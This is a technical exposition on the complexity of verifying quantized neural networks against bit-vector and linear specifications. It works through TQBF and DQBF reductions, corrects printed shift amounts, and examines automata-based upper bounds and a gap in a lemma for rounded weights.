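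The idea comes from research on bit-vector logic. In *Complexity of Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoded Bit-Width*, Kovásznai, Fröhlich and Biere (2012) used words of 2^k bits with patterns such as 0101 and 0011, which they call binary magic numbers.

Henzinger and colleagues use gadgets in the network to build words with these patterns. A polynomial-time reduction cannot write the patterns into the specification, because each has 2^k digits, and it cannot describe them with bitwise operations alone, because those never relate one position to another. The network can relate positions, because a bit-shift moves every bit to a different position. The construction starts with the word that consists only of ones.

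### The all-ones word

The gadget for the all-ones word has one input neuron x_g and three output neurons:

- y_g outputs x_g unchanged;
- y'_g shifts x_g by 2^k − 1 places, which leaves only the leftmost bit;
- y''_g shifts x_g by one place.

The output condition requires y'_g = 1 and y''_g & y_g = y''_g. The first equation means that the leftmost bit of x_g is 1, and the second means that y_g has a 1 wherever y''_g does. Each position of y''_g holds the bit one place to the left in y_g, so if a bit of y_g is 1, the next bit to its right must also be 1. Together, the equations force all bits to be 1.

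At width 4, the input 1111 gives y'_g = 0001 and y''_g = 0111, and both equations hold. The input 1101 also starts with 1, but y''_g is 0110 and y''_g & y_g is 0100, so it fails the condition.

The appendix writes ¬y''_g ∨ y_g in place of the second equation. This is a word, not an equation, so the bit-vector language does not allow it as a formula. The equation above has the intended meaning.

Henzinger and colleagues use the gadget because the all-ones word is too long to write as a constant. But the language includes bitwise NOT, so ~0 denotes the all-ones word at any width. The single equation y_g = ~0 can therefore replace the other two, which makes y'_g and y''_g unnecessary.

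When k is large, no network of polynomial size can return the all-ones word on every input, although the proof sketch claims that this gadget does. On input 0, a network computes only with its weights and biases, and polynomially many short weights and biases can produce only numbers with polynomially many bits. A word of 2^k ones must therefore come from the input. The version in the appendix works because it accepts any word as input and its output condition rejects all but the correct one.

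### The fixed pattern for a universal variable

The gadget for a universal variable first builds one block of the pattern, 2^u zeros followed by 2^u ones, from the all-ones word. One neuron shifts the all-ones word by 2^u places, and another shifts it by 2^(u+1) places. The shifted words start with 2^u and 2^(u+1) zeros, respectively, and continue with ones. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the ones they share and leaves the block, followed by zeros.

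The gadget then runs k − u − 1 stages, each of which doubles the number of blocks. In stage j, it adds the current word to a copy of itself shifted by 2^(u+j) places, the total length of the blocks produced so far. The ones in the copy fall where the original has zeros, so the addition causes no carries.

For the variable a in the table above, k is 2 and u is 0. The gadget turns 1111 into 0101 as follows:

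1. Shifting 1111 by one place gives 0111, and shifting it by two places gives 0011.
2. The subtraction 0111 − 0011 gives 0100, or 7 − 3 = 4 in decimal.
3. Shifting 0100 by two places gives 0001, and the sum of the two is 0101, or 4 + 1 = 5.

The appendix to Henzinger and colleagues' paper gives different shifts. For the subtraction, it uses shifts of 2^u and 2^(2u) places, where 2^(2u) is probably a misprint for 2·2^u. For a variable with u = 0, both shifts are by one place, and the result, 0111 − 0111, is zero. For the copying stages, the appendix gives a shift of u + j places instead of 2^(u+j). In the example, this would shift 0100 by one place and produce 0110.

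With three universal variables and words of eight bits, the gadgets give these results:

| u | Shifts for the block | Block | Copying shifts | Final word | Final word with the printed shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 01000000 | 2, then 4 | 01010101 | 00000000 |
| 1 | 2 and 4 | 00110000 | 4 | 00110011 | 00111100 |
| 2 | 4 and 8 | 00001111 | none | 00001111 | 00001111 |

In every formula with a universal variable, one such variable has u = 0, so the printed shifts always produce a wrong word. They can also produce a wrong answer. For example, ∀x ¬x is false, but if the word for x is 00 instead of 01, then ~x is 11 and the formula appears to be true. The corrected shifts are numerals of at most k + 1 digits, so the reduction still takes polynomial time.

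The appendix assigns shifts to the connections between neurons, while the definition of a layer assigns one shift to each neuron. This makes no difference here, because every neuron that shifts has only one incoming connection with a nonzero weight.

### The copied truth table for an existential variable

Each existential variable has its own input neuron z, whose first 2^u bits contain the truth table. The gadget has to make sure that the other bits are 0 and then repeat the table until it fills the word.

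To check the other bits, a neuron shifts the all-ones word by 2^u places. The result, h, has zeros in the first 2^u positions and ones elsewhere. The output condition requires z = z & ~h, which holds exactly when z has no ones after the first 2^u positions.

Henzinger and colleagues say only that the copying gadget works like the one for universal variables. However, its shifts must be half as long, because the copied block has 2^u bits instead of 2^(u+1). Stage j therefore shifts by 2^(u+j−1) places, and filling the word takes k − u stages.

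In ∃y ∀x (x XOR y), no universal variable precedes y, so u is 0 and the truth table has one bit. The word h is 01, which limits z to 00 and 10. The single copying stage shifts by one place, which leaves 00 unchanged and turns 10 into 10 + 01 = 11, so the word for y can only be 00 or 11. With the longer shift from the universal gadget, 10 would remain 10, and the false formula would appear to be true.

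For the formula ∀x ∃y (x XOR y), u is 1. Shifting the all-ones word by two places gives h = 00, so z is unrestricted, and there are no copying stages. y can be any of the four words.

The four-bit formula ∀a ∃y ∀b (y XOR a) needs both parts of the gadget. The truth table of y is 10, so z is 1000. One stage, shifting by two places, gives 1000 + 0010 = 1010. Since a is 0101, the XOR is 1111 and the formula is true.

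### Why the reduction gives the right answer

The output condition combines the conditions of all gadgets with the equation φ(y_1, …, y_n) = y_g, where y_1, …, y_n are the words of the variables and φ uses bitwise operations.

If the quantified formula is true, then suitable truth tables exist, and we can use them as the first bits of the inputs z and set the remaining bits to zero. If we also set x_g to the all-ones word, every gadget condition holds. Each bit position then represents one assignment to the universal variables, along with the values that the truth tables give the existential variables. Since φ is true for each of these assignments, its bitwise value is the all-ones word, and the output condition holds. The appendix sets the input of the all-ones gadget to 0 here, which must be a slip, because it violates y'_g = 1.

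Conversely, suppose some input meets the output condition. The gadget conditions force y_g to be the all-ones word, so the universal variables have their correct patterns. The first 2^u bits of each z form a truth table that depends only on the universal variables to the left of z. Because φ evaluates to the all-ones word, these tables make φ true in all 2^k cases, so the quantified formula is true.

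The answer to the reachability question is therefore "yes" exactly when the formula is true.

### The size of the construction

The words in this network have 2^k bits, but the reduction outputs only the neurons, their connections and the numerals for widths and shifts.

The gadget for a universal variable needs two neurons for the shifts, one for the subtraction and three for each copying stage. In each copying stage, one neuron keeps the word, one shifts it and one adds the results. The gadget therefore has at most 3k neurons. The gadget for an existential variable needs at most 3k + 3, including its input neuron. Henzinger and colleagues give an upper limit of 2k + 4 neurons per gadget, which is too low because each copying stage has three neurons instead of two. The correction changes only a constant factor.

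All weights are −1, 0 or 1, all biases are 0, and every width or shift takes at most k + 1 digits. With n gadgets of about 3k neurons each and numerals of about k digits, the total length grows at most in proportion to n³, as Henzinger and colleagues state. Some words are ready several layers before the output, so extra neurons pass them on unchanged. The network has about 2k layers, and each passes on a number of words proportional to n, so the n³ bound still holds with these neurons included.

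The specification has one copy of φ and a few short equations per variable. Its length, including the numerals for the widths, is at most proportional to n times the length of φ.

For a formula with 20 universal and 20 existential variables, the gadgets have fewer than 2,500 neurons in total. Each word has 1,048,576 bits. An input that proves the answer is "yes" consists of one all-ones word and 20 truth tables, or about 22 million bits.

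The reduction needs short weights, because storing every weight as a word of 2^k bits would make the network's description exponentially long.

With a width of 8 bits, the construction can handle only three universal variables. Deciding formulas with three universal variables is in NP, because such a formula can be expanded into eight copies of φ, one for each assignment to those variables, with a separate copy of each existential variable for each assignment to the universal variables it depends on. The proof of PSPACE-hardness therefore requires an unbounded number of universal variables, and each additional one doubles the width.

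### A shorter proof with shifts alone

The gadgets compute the patterns by subtraction and addition, but the theorem can be proved without either operation. The complete words can instead be inputs, guessed in the search for a counterexample and checked by the specification. The network then only has to supply shifted copies.

This version has one input for each variable and one for the all-ones word. Its single layer outputs every input unchanged. For each variable, it also outputs that variable's word shifted by 2^u places and the all-ones word shifted by 2^u places, again called h. The specification requires the all-ones word to equal ~0 and adds these conditions:

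- For a universal variable with word c and shifted copy s, it requires c & ~h = 0 and s = ~c & h. The first 2^u bits must then be 0, and every later bit must differ from the bit 2^u places to its left.
- For an existential variable with word y and shifted copy t, it requires t = y & h. Every bit after the first 2^u must then equal the bit 2^u places to its left.

The word 0101 passes the test for a universal variable with u = 0. In this case h is 0111, and the word passes because s and ~c & h (1010 & 0111) are both 0010. For an existential variable with u = 1, h is 0011. The word 1010 passes because t and y & h are both 0010, but 1100 fails because t is 0011 and y & h is 0000. The formula ∀a ∃y ∀b (y XOR b) would need y to be 1100.

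The final equation still requires φ to evaluate to the all-ones word. The network has at most 3n + 1 output neurons, and each copies or shifts a single input. No neuron adds anything, and the clamps never change a value. PSPACE-hardness therefore requires neither depth nor weights other than 0 and 1, as long as the network can shift words by exponentially many places.

### How far the theorem reaches

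The theorem gives only a lower bound, as Henzinger and colleagues note. They add that the problem is in NEXPTIME, because a counterexample has at most exponentially many bits and checking it takes exponential time. They leave the gap between PSPACE and NEXPTIME open. Alsmann and colleagues say the result is widely misunderstood and stress that it shows PSPACE-hardness, not PSPACE-completeness.

If shifts are written in binary, as the theorem assumes, the lower bound can rise to NEXPTIME. In TQBF, an existential variable may depend on every universal variable to its left. DQBF (dependency quantified Boolean formulas) generalizes this by listing, for each existential variable, the universal variables it may depend on. For example, y may depend only on b, and z only on a. Deciding whether such formulas are true is NEXPTIME-complete.

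The network that only shifts can handle these lists after a small change to the specification. Number the universal variables from 0, so that variable i has a word c that alternates between 2^i zeros and 2^i ones. To make y independent of variable i, let t be y shifted by 2^i places and require t & c = y & c. Wherever c has a 1, the position 2^i places to the left describes the same case except that the variable is 0, so the equation forces y to have the same value at both positions.

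For example, let a be 0101 and b be 0011, and suppose y may depend only on b. The word y = 1100 meets the condition for a, because t is 0110 and both sides equal 0100. The word y = 1010 violates it, because t & c is 0101 and y & c is 0000. Adding one such equation for each universal variable missing from a dependency list turns a DQBF formula into a reachability problem of polynomial size. Reachability is therefore NEXPTIME-hard, and the upper bound of Henzinger and colleagues makes it NEXPTIME-complete. This agrees with a result about bit-vector logic, where bitwise operations, equations and shifts by constants are enough for NEXPTIME-completeness.

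The PSPACE upper bound that Alsmann and colleagues prove for fixed-point networks does not contradict this, because their networks have no separate shifts. To shift a word by s places, such a network must multiply it by the weight 2^(−s), and writing this weight as a fraction takes about s digits. A shift by exponentially many places would therefore make the network's description exponentially long.

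The specification language also goes beyond what most applications need. Henzinger and colleagues point out that most specifications in practice are Boolean combinations of linear inequalities, which need only one extra output neuron per inequality. For a digit classifier and an image labelled 9, each of the nine wrong digits gets a neuron with weight 1 from its own output and weight −1 from the output for 9. After the clamp, this neuron is 0 unless the wrong digit has the larger output. With t_0, …, t_8 for the nine neurons, the formula

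¬(t_0 = 0 ∧ t_1 = 0 ∧ … ∧ t_8 = 0)

says that the classifier prefers some wrong digit.

Formulas like this one only test whether whole numbers are 0. The hardness proof uses equations such as t = y & h, which compare two words in 2^k positions at once, and the usual robustness properties contain nothing similar. The theorem therefore does not show that verifying robustness is PSPACE-hard, even for networks with very long words.

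Henzinger and colleagues attribute the additional hardness to the network, because satisfiability for the specification language alone is in NP. Alsmann and colleagues instead attribute it to the specification language. Henzinger and colleagues also suggest that the theorem helps explain why solvers handle only small quantized networks. However, the network in their experiments uses 6-bit quantization, and verification is in NP when the bit width is fixed.

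## Which assumptions make the problem harder than NP

Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra hardness to the network, since the bit-vector language alone is in NP. Alsmann and colleagues conclude that the specification language is the cause, not quantization, because verification with linear specifications stays in NP. They add that bit-vector specifications can describe non-convex sets.

Each argument is that a particular assumption makes the problem harder than NP, because the problem is in NP without it. This shows only that the assumption is necessary. The hardness proof combines exponentially long words, a network that moves information between bit positions, and a property that compares words position by position. With short words, the problem is in NP for either specification language, as the previous sections showed, so the other two assumptions have to be tested with long words.

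### Long words whose positions do not interact

If the network only copies its inputs, reachability amounts to satisfiability for the bit-vector specification. Fröhlich, Kovásznai and Biere, in *More on the Complexity of Quantifier-Free Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoding*, determined how the complexity of such formulas depends on shifts when widths are binary numerals:

| Operations allowed | Complexity of satisfiability |
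|---|---|
| bitwise operations and equality | NP-complete |
| the same, plus shifts by one place | PSPACE-complete |
| the same, plus shifts by any constant number of places | NEXPTIME-complete |

They explain the differences by how far apart two bits can be and still affect each other.

Without shifts, long words are unnecessary. One position is enough to show that two words differ, and equal words stay equal when any positions are deleted. A satisfying assignment therefore needs at most one position for each equation in the formula, and the shortened assignment is a certificate of polynomial length.

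For example, suppose x and y must satisfy x ≠ y, x & y ≠ 0 and x | y = ~0. The eight-bit words x = 11110011 and y = 00111111 do. They differ in the first position, and both have a 1 in the third, so x & y is not 0. Keeping only these two positions gives x = 11 and y = 01, which still satisfy all three conditions. Repeating the leftmost bit of each word extends this solution to eight bits, or to a million. At eight bits, it gives x = 11111111 and y = 00000001, which also satisfy the conditions.

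Constants need extra care because a constant such as 5 has different bits in different positions. A numeral of k digits can have ones only in the last k positions, so Fröhlich and colleagues split those positions off as separate one-bit words and shorten the rest, where every constant is 0.

Long words and bitwise properties are therefore not enough to leave NP. Henzinger and colleagues are right that the network has to contribute something.

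### Shifts by one place

Deleting positions no longer works once a formula can compare neighbours. Writing >> 1 for a shift to the right by one place, consider two four-bit words with

a >> 1 = ~a and b >> 1 = a XOR b.

The shift brings a 0 into the first position, so a must start with 1 and then alternate, which gives a = 1010. The second equation then forces b = 1100. From left to right, the pairs of bits from b and a are 11, 10, 01 and 00, which is a countdown from 3 to 0 in binary. A third word c with c >> 1 = c XOR (a & b) extends the count to eight positions. With k words, k such equations force a countdown from 2^k − 1, so all 2^k positions are different and none can be deleted. Fröhlich and colleagues use the same principle with left shifts and count upwards.

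These words can represent the universal variables of a quantified Boolean formula, with the outermost variable changing most slowly. In ∀b ∃y ∀a, the value of y may depend on b but not on a. Since b is 1100, the first two bits of y must be equal, and so must the last two. The bits that must agree are adjacent, so the formula only needs to require that y stay the same from one bit to the next wherever b does. The word m = ~(b XOR (b >> 1)) = 0101 marks each bit of b that equals the bit to its left, and the condition is y & m = (y >> 1) & m. For example, y = 0011 satisfies this condition, but y = 0101 does not. The same method works for every TQBF formula, because each existential variable may depend on all universal variables to its left.

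The problem stays in PSPACE with shifts by one. An algorithm can guess all words together, one position at a time. It must store each word's previous bit, whether each equation has held so far, and its current position, which takes 20 bits for words of a million bits. Any algorithm that guesses within polynomial memory can be replaced by one that uses polynomial memory without guessing.

Addition fits the same scheme because a carry moves only one place at a time. Fröhlich and colleagues show that the logic stays in PSPACE when it includes addition, multiplication by constants and comparisons. These operations are enough to describe a quantized layer whose shifts have polynomial length, since a longer shift can be built from shifts by one place. Reachability with bit-vector specifications is therefore PSPACE-complete for the networks of Henzinger and colleagues when the shifts are written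 in unary.

Multiplying two variables raises the complexity to NEXPTIME. A formula can shift a word by c places by multiplying it by 2^c, and it can compute 2^c by repeated squaring in about log₂ c multiplications. A neuron multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights, so it cannot do the repeated squaring.

### Shifts by any distance

To handle a shift by c places, the algorithm would have to store the last c positions, and c can be exponential in the length of the formula. The additional power comes from dependencies that no order of quantifiers can express.

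For example, let a and b be universal variables, let y depend only on a and z only on b, and require that y XOR z equal a & b. In the order from the previous section, a is 0101, b is 0011 and a & b is 0001. The possible words for y are 0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111, and those for z are 0000, 0011, 1100 and 1111. All of these contain an even number of ones, and so does the XOR of any two of them, so y XOR z can never be 0001 and the formula is false. If z may depend on a as well, y = 0000 and z = 0001 make the formula true.

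To check such dependencies for k universal variables, a formula has to compare bits up to 2^(k−1) positions apart. Kovásznai and colleagues used such comparisons in a reduction from DQBF to prove that the logic with long shifts is NEXPTIME-hard.

None of these papers states that verification is NEXPTIME-complete in the model of Henzinger and colleagues, but the shift-only network from the previous section extends the result to that model. The construction works there because words are unsigned, so each shift fills the vacated positions with zeros, and because shift amounts are written in binary.

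### Networks that multiply by rounded weights

Alsmann and colleagues take rational weights and a fixed-point format as the problem's inputs. Their network rounds the weights first, then the result of every operation. The TQBF reduction does not carry over directly, because their model has no separate bit-shifts, and without them the reduction's long shifts would need weights too long to write down. Alsmann and colleagues still cite the reduction as a lower bound for their model and describe it as independent of the arithmetic.

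A weight of ½ closes this gap because it shifts a word by one place, which is enough for PSPACE-hardness. But the model uses signed words and leaves the rounding mode open, so the construction has to ensure that neither affects the result.

The construction can avoid signs and overflow by using numbers in [0, 1) and treating their f fractional bits as the word. It can avoid rounding by requiring the last bit to be 0, which makes halving exact in every rounding mode. If the specification fixes one input v at 2·2^(−f), a neuron that computes 1 − v outputs f − 1 ones followed by a 0. This word marks the usable positions, and all equations from the countdown apply only there. With f = 2^k + 1, the construction decides TQBF formulas with k universal variables, using only the weights −1, ½, 0 and 1.

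Rounded weights also let a network shift a word many places at once. Consider a network that multiplies an integer x by 3, multiplies the result by ⅓, and subtracts that from x. In exact arithmetic, the output is always 0. With four fractional bits, however, ⅓ rounds to 5/16. For x = 5, the network computes 15, then 4.6875, and finally 0.3125. In binary, 0101.0000 has become 0000.0101, a shift of four places to the right.

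The same happens for every even f, if the format can represent 3x. Rounding down or to the nearest value turns ⅓ into (1 − 2^(−f))/3, and the output is x·2^(−f). The weights 3, ⅓ and −1 thus produce a shift by f places, even though f may be exponentially larger than the network's description. If the format rounds up, the same method gives a shift by f − 1 places, and halving the result shifts it by one more.

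This single distance is enough for NEXPTIME-hardness when the integer part is exponentially long too. A word of about f² bits can be read as a square with rows of f bits. Halving lines up each cell with its neighbour in the row, and the long shift lines it up with its neighbour in the next row, so neighbouring cells can be compared. A bit-vector specification can then state a NEXPTIME-complete tiling problem: fill a 2^n by 2^n square with tiles from a given list so that all neighbouring tiles match. The specification uses one word for each type of tile and about 2n words to count rows and columns. An extra row of zeros at the end keeps every shift exact.

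None of the papers contains this argument. The argument implies that the PSPACE upper bound of Alsmann and colleagues cannot cover weights such as ⅓ unless PSPACE equals NEXPTIME. Weights with short, exact binary representations, such as 3 and ½, do not cause this problem.

### Linear specifications with long words

Alsmann and colleagues also claim that verification with linear specifications stays NP-complete when the format is given by binary numerals (their Theorem 6). Their certificate is an input, so they have to show that a short input exists. To do so, they cite the theorem that every solvable linear program has a solution of polynomial length, but that theorem concerns exact fractions. The short solution may not be representable in the fixed-point format, and it may stop being a solution when the network rounds.

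A network with two inputs x and u shows that the step fails. Its outputs are u, u/2 and 3x + u, and the specification requires

u > 0, u/2 = 0 and 3x + u = 1.

No exact numbers satisfy these conditions. In a format with f fractional bits that rounds down, u must be the smallest positive number, 2^(−f), so x must be (1 − 2^(−f))/3. With f = 4, u is 1/16 and x is 5/16, or 0.0101 in binary. With f = 1,000,000, the only possible x has 500,000 copies of 01 after the point. Writing f itself takes only 20 binary digits, so a guess of polynomial length would be too short to write out x.

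The theorem still holds for weights with short, exact binary representations. The long x above has a short description, (1 − 2^(−f))/3, and a certificate can use such descriptions. The certificate records which case applies in each ReLU and each overflow. Once these cases are fixed, the remaining constraints form an integer program with short coefficients. Only its constants are long, and each can be written as a short combination of 2^f and 2^b, where b is the total width.

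If the program is solvable, its linear relaxation has a corner whose coordinates are short combinations of 1, 2^f and 2^b, divided by a short integer. A standard theorem on integer programs guarantees an integer solution whose distance from this corner takes only polynomially many digits to write. The certificate gives the corner and the distance to the solution. A computer can check divisibility by modular exponentiation and compare the sizes without writing out the long numbers. With a weight such as ⅓, 2^f also enters the coefficients, and the bound on the distance becomes too large, so the argument does not settle that case.

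For the networks of Henzinger and colleagues, which allow shifts of any distance, the problem is probably outside NP even with linear specifications. The proof uses David Plaisted's encoding of clauses as polynomials. With two variables A and B, for example, each number r from 0 to 5 stands for an assignment in which A is true if r is divisible by 2 and B is true if r is divisible by 3. The polynomial for a clause has e^(2πir/6) as a root exactly when the assignment for r makes the clause false.

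| Clause | False for r = | Polynomial | Value at X = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ∨ B | 1, 5 | X² − X + 1 | 13 |
| A ∨ ¬B | 3 | X + 1 | 5 |
| ¬A ∨ B | 2, 4 | X² + X + 1 | 21 |
| ¬A ∨ ¬B | 0 | X − 1 | 3 |

The four clauses together are unsatisfiable, so every r makes one of them false. The product of the polynomials is therefore X⁶ − 1. At X = 4, the product is 13·5·21·3 = 4095 = 4⁶ − 1. Without one of the clauses, the formula is satisfiable and the product is no longer divisible by 4095.

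For n variables, the construction uses n different primes and replaces 6 with their product P. A formula is then unsatisfiable exactly when X^P − 1 divides the product of the formula's polynomials, where X is a sufficiently large power of two. The exponents are exponentially large, but they take few digits to write, and each polynomial has only polynomially many terms.

A network with long shifts can test this divisibility. To check that z = 2^s·x for a positive x, it shifts z and z − 1 by s places, and the specification requires the results to be x and x − 1. Linear equations can then add up the terms of each polynomial and require the final product to equal q·(X^P − 1) for some input q. The answer to this reachability question is "yes" exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so the problem is hard for coNP, the class of problems whose complements are in NP. If the problem were in NP,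 every unsatisfiable formula would have a short certificate of this, which most theorists consider unlikely.

Linear specifications are nevertheless weaker than bitwise ones. With a linear specification, a network of polynomial size cannot accept exactly the words that have ones only in every second position, once the words are exponentially long. When the case for every clamp is fixed, the network and the specification amount to linear inequalities over some number m of integer unknowns. If more than 2^m words pass, two of them have solutions that agree in the parity of every unknown, so the midpoint of these solutions is also an integer solution. But the midpoint of two different words of this kind always has a one in a forbidden position. A bit-vector specification can accept exactly these words with a single shifted copy, by forcing an alternating mask as above.

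### Who is right about the extra hardness

Combining these results gives the following picture, where a short width or distance is at most polynomial in the length of the problem, and the weights have short, exact representations:

| Word width | Distance between interacting bits | Specification | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | any | linear or bit-vector | NP-complete |
| exponential | none | bit-vector | NP-complete |
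| exponential | short | linear | NP-complete |
| exponential | short | bit-vector | PSPACE-complete |
| exponential | any | linear | NP-hard and coNP-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| exponential | any | bit-vector | NEXPTIME-complete |

When bits interact only over short distances, changing the specification language from linear to bit-vector raises the complexity from NP to PSPACE, as Alsmann and colleagues say. Letting neighbouring bits interact while keeping a bit-vector specification has the same effect, which supports Henzinger and colleagues. In this setting, neither change is enough by itself. With long shifts, the network alone probably takes the problem outside NP, so Henzinger and colleagues' explanation is better for the model they use.

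Bit-vector specifications are harder because one bitwise equation imposes a separate condition on each of exponentially many positions. Non-convexity does not explain the difference. A disjunction of linear inequalities can also describe a non-convex set, but a certificate can record which inequality holds, so the problem stays in NP wherever single linear specifications do. Quantization may also be a cause, because the shift by f places in the example with ⅓ exists only because the format rounds that weight.

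### Binary-encoded widths in practice

Every entry above NP in the table requires words that are exponentially long compared with the problem's description. Kovásznai and colleagues prove that a family of bit-vector problems stays in NP, even when the widths are written in binary, if the largest width is at most polynomial in the length of the formula. They call such a family bit-width bounded.

Deployed quantized networks easily satisfy this condition. The network Henzinger and colleagues tested has 52,650 parameters, so its description is far longer than any word it computes.

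Even if the user can choose the width, writing it in binary or unary makes little difference for a network with tens of thousands of weights. A request for 64-bit words takes seven binary digits or 64 unary symbols. The two notations lead to different complexity classes only if users may request widths that grow exponentially with the length of the request, such as a million or a billion bits.

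## Upper bounds from automata that read numbers bit by bit

An algorithm with polynomial memory can process an exponentially long counterexample without storing it, by going through all the words together, one bit position at a time. The previous section used this method for bit-vector formulas with shifts by one place. Alsmann and colleagues use automata to apply it to whole networks, and conclude that verifying fixed-point networks against bit-vector specifications is PSPACE-complete (their Theorem 9). The multiplication step in their proof has a gap, but the result holds for weights with short, exact binary representations.

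### Subtraction and ReLU on four-bit words

A finite automaton reads a word symbol by symbol, updates its state after each one, and accepts the word if it ends in a final state. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible moves at each step and accepts if at least one sequence of moves ends in a final state. It can therefore guess something early and check the guess later.

Automata can check sums because column addition only needs a carry from one column to the next. *On the Construction of Automata from Linear Arithmetic Constraints* (Wolper and Boigelot, 2000) gives general algorithms for building such automata. *Verifying And Interpreting Neural Networks using Finite Automata* (Sälzer, Alsmann et al., 2022) applies the approach to networks with real-valued inputs. This requires Büchi automata, which read infinitely long words, whereas ordinary automata are enough for a quantized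 network.

For a single neuron z = ReLU(x − y) on signed four-bit words, the automaton reads one bit each of x, y and z per step, starting from the right. The leftmost bit counts as −8, so values range from −8 to 7. At each step, the automaton adds the carry to the bit of x and subtracts the bit of y. The next bit of the difference is 1 if the total is odd and 0 otherwise. The new carry is half the total, rounded down, which is always 0 or −1.

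The ReLU is difficult to handle because the sign of x − y is the last bit to arrive but determines every bit of z. The automaton therefore guesses at the start whether the neuron is active. Each bit of z must then equal the corresponding bit of x − y if the guess is "active", or 0 if it is "inactive". At the end, the automaton checks the guess against the sign.

For x = 5 (0101), y = 2 (0010) and z = 3 (0011), the accepting run starts in position 0 with carry 0 and the guess "active":

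| Bits of x, y, z | Total | Bit of x − y | State afterwards: position, carry, guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, active |
| 0, 1, 1 | −1 | 1 | 2, −1, active |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 3, 0, active |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 4, 0, active |

The last bit of the difference is 0, so the difference is not negative and the guess was right. With x = 2 and y = 5, the difference is 1101, or −3. The automaton then accepts only z = 0000, with the guess "inactive".

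The automaton also has to guess at the start whether a value will overflow. For example, the difference 7 − (−7) = 14 is too large for the format, so a network that cuts off large values returns 7. The lowest bit of 14 is 0 but the lowest bit of 7 is 1, so the outcome already affects the first step. Alsmann and colleagues detect overflow at the sign bit, where the carry in differs from the carry out. Their state has only two labels per neuron, active and inactive, but adding a third label for "cut off" solves the problem.

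To round to the nearest value, the automaton makes one more guess. Suppose the neuron halves the difference of 3 from the table. Dropping the last bit of 0011 gives 1, with a remainder of ½. The automaton guesses at the start that rounding will add 1, which makes the output 2, and later confirms that the remainder is at least ½. The bit-shift of Henzinger and colleagues rounds down, so it doesn't need this guess.

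### Succinct automata

For a whole network, the state consists of a position counter, the carries, the dropped fractions, the rounding guesses and the activation pattern. Only the counter grows with the word width, and it grows logarithmically. For the subtraction neuron with million-bit words, the counter takes 20 bits and the carry and the guess take one bit each, so the state has 22 bits, while x, y and z have three million bits in total.

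The automaton still has too many states for any algorithm to write out a table of all its moves, since a network with 1,000 ReLU neurons has 2^1000 activation patterns. Alsmann and colleagues instead use a succinct automaton, which consists of two polynomial-time procedures that take short descriptions of states as input. One decides whether the automaton can move from one given state to another on a given symbol, and the other decides whether a given state is final.

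The specification also becomes an automaton. For each equation between words, it stores a flag that starts at 1 and drops to 0 at the first position where the two sides differ. An equation holds if its flag is still 1 at the end, and a negated equation holds if its flag is 0. For constants, the automaton looks up the bit it needs at each position. The proof gives the state a space bound proportional to the width b, which would be exponential, but the counter needs only about log₂ b bits, which matches the lemma's bound.

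Alsmann and colleagues combine the network with the specification by running both automata side by side on the same bits. A combined state is a pair of states, so its description is only as long as the two states' descriptions together. For example, the property z = x & ~y holds for the subtraction neuron when x ≥ y and no column has to borrow. For x = 5 and y = 2, the right-hand side is 0101. It agrees with z = 0011 in the lowest bit but not in the next one, so the flag drops to 0 in the second step. The combined automaton for the violation ¬(z = x & ~y) therefore accepts, and these inputs are a counterexample.

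The property holds on all inputs exactly when the combined automaton accepts no word. Checking this takes polynomial memory, by a 1983 theorem of Galperin and Wigderson on succinctly described graphs. As with bit-vector formulas, the algorithm guesses the bits position by position and keeps only the current state in memory.

Savitch's theorem shows that guessing is unnecessary. To check whether the automaton can get from state p to state q in 1,048,576 steps, an algorithm tries every state m as the halfway point. For each m, it checks whether the automaton can get from p to m in 524,288 steps and from m to q in another 524,288, reusing the same memory for both checks. It splits each half in the same way. After 20 halvings, only single steps remain, so the algorithm never stores more than about 20 midpoints at once. It may take an extremely long time, because it tries every state as a midpoint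 at every level.

### Multiplication by long weights

Multiplication is the least complete part of the printed proof. Alsmann and colleagues say that the automaton updates its carries "by using the t-th bit of each weight" when it reads the t-th bits of the inputs. Correct multiplication requires multiplying every bit of the input by every bit of the weight. Multiplying only bits in equal positions would give 3·3 = 3, because 11 & 11 = 11 in binary.

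If the weights are integers, the automaton can use the whole weight in each step. The neuron from the first section has weights 5 and −3 and bias 2. The carry starts at 2, the bias. For the inputs 6 (0110) and 3 (0011), the totals are

1. 2 + 5·0 − 3·1 = −1, which gives the bit 1 and the carry −1;
2. −1 + 5·1 − 3·1 = 1, which gives the bit 1 and the carry 0;
3. 0 + 5·1 − 3·0 = 5, which gives the bit 1 and the carry 2;
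4. 2 + 5·0 − 3·0 = 2, which gives the bit 0 and the carry 1.

The remaining carry of 1 becomes the fifth bit, so the sum is 10111, or 23. The carry stays small because each step halves it. For this neuron, the carry always lies between −3 and 4, however long the words are. In general, its absolute value never exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the bias.

Multiplying by a weight such as 5/4 amounts to multiplying by an integer and then shifting the result by two places. Each output bit then comes from two positions further left in the sum, so the automaton reads it two steps before it can check it and has to store two output bits in the meantime. In a hidden layer, it guesses these bits and checks them in the same way. A weight with s fractional digits therefore requires s bits of memory, which is acceptable if s is at most polynomial in the length of the problem. This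 extends the argument to weights with short, exact binary representations. Ordinary trained weights are of this kind, since every 32-bit floating-point number is an integer multiple of 2^(−149).

The weight ⅓ is short as a fraction, but after rounding to f fractional binary digits it is about f digits long. Alsmann and colleagues show how to compute any one of those digits quickly, so there is no need to store them. To find the i-th digit of p/q, they compute the remainder of p·2^(i−1) divided by q and check whether twice the remainder is at least q. For the millionth digit of ⅓, the remainder of 2^999,999 divided by 3 is 2, and twice that is 4, which is more than 3, so the digit is 1.

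But the automaton would also have to remember digits it has already read. The network in the previous section, with weights 3, ⅓ and −1, shifts an integer by f places. With f = 4, it turns 0101.0000 into 0000.0101. An automaton that reads both words from the right reads all the ones of the output before any of the input's, so it must store the output to compare the two. If f is a million and the integer part is about as long, there are about 2^1,000,000 possible outputs. The automaton needs a different state for each, so describing a state takes about a million bits. According to the lemma of Alsmann and colleagues, the length of the description should be polynomial in the size of the network and the number of bits in f, which is about 20. The lemma is therefore false for such weights. A different method is unlikely to prove the theorem for them, because verification with such weights is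 NEXPTIME-hard.

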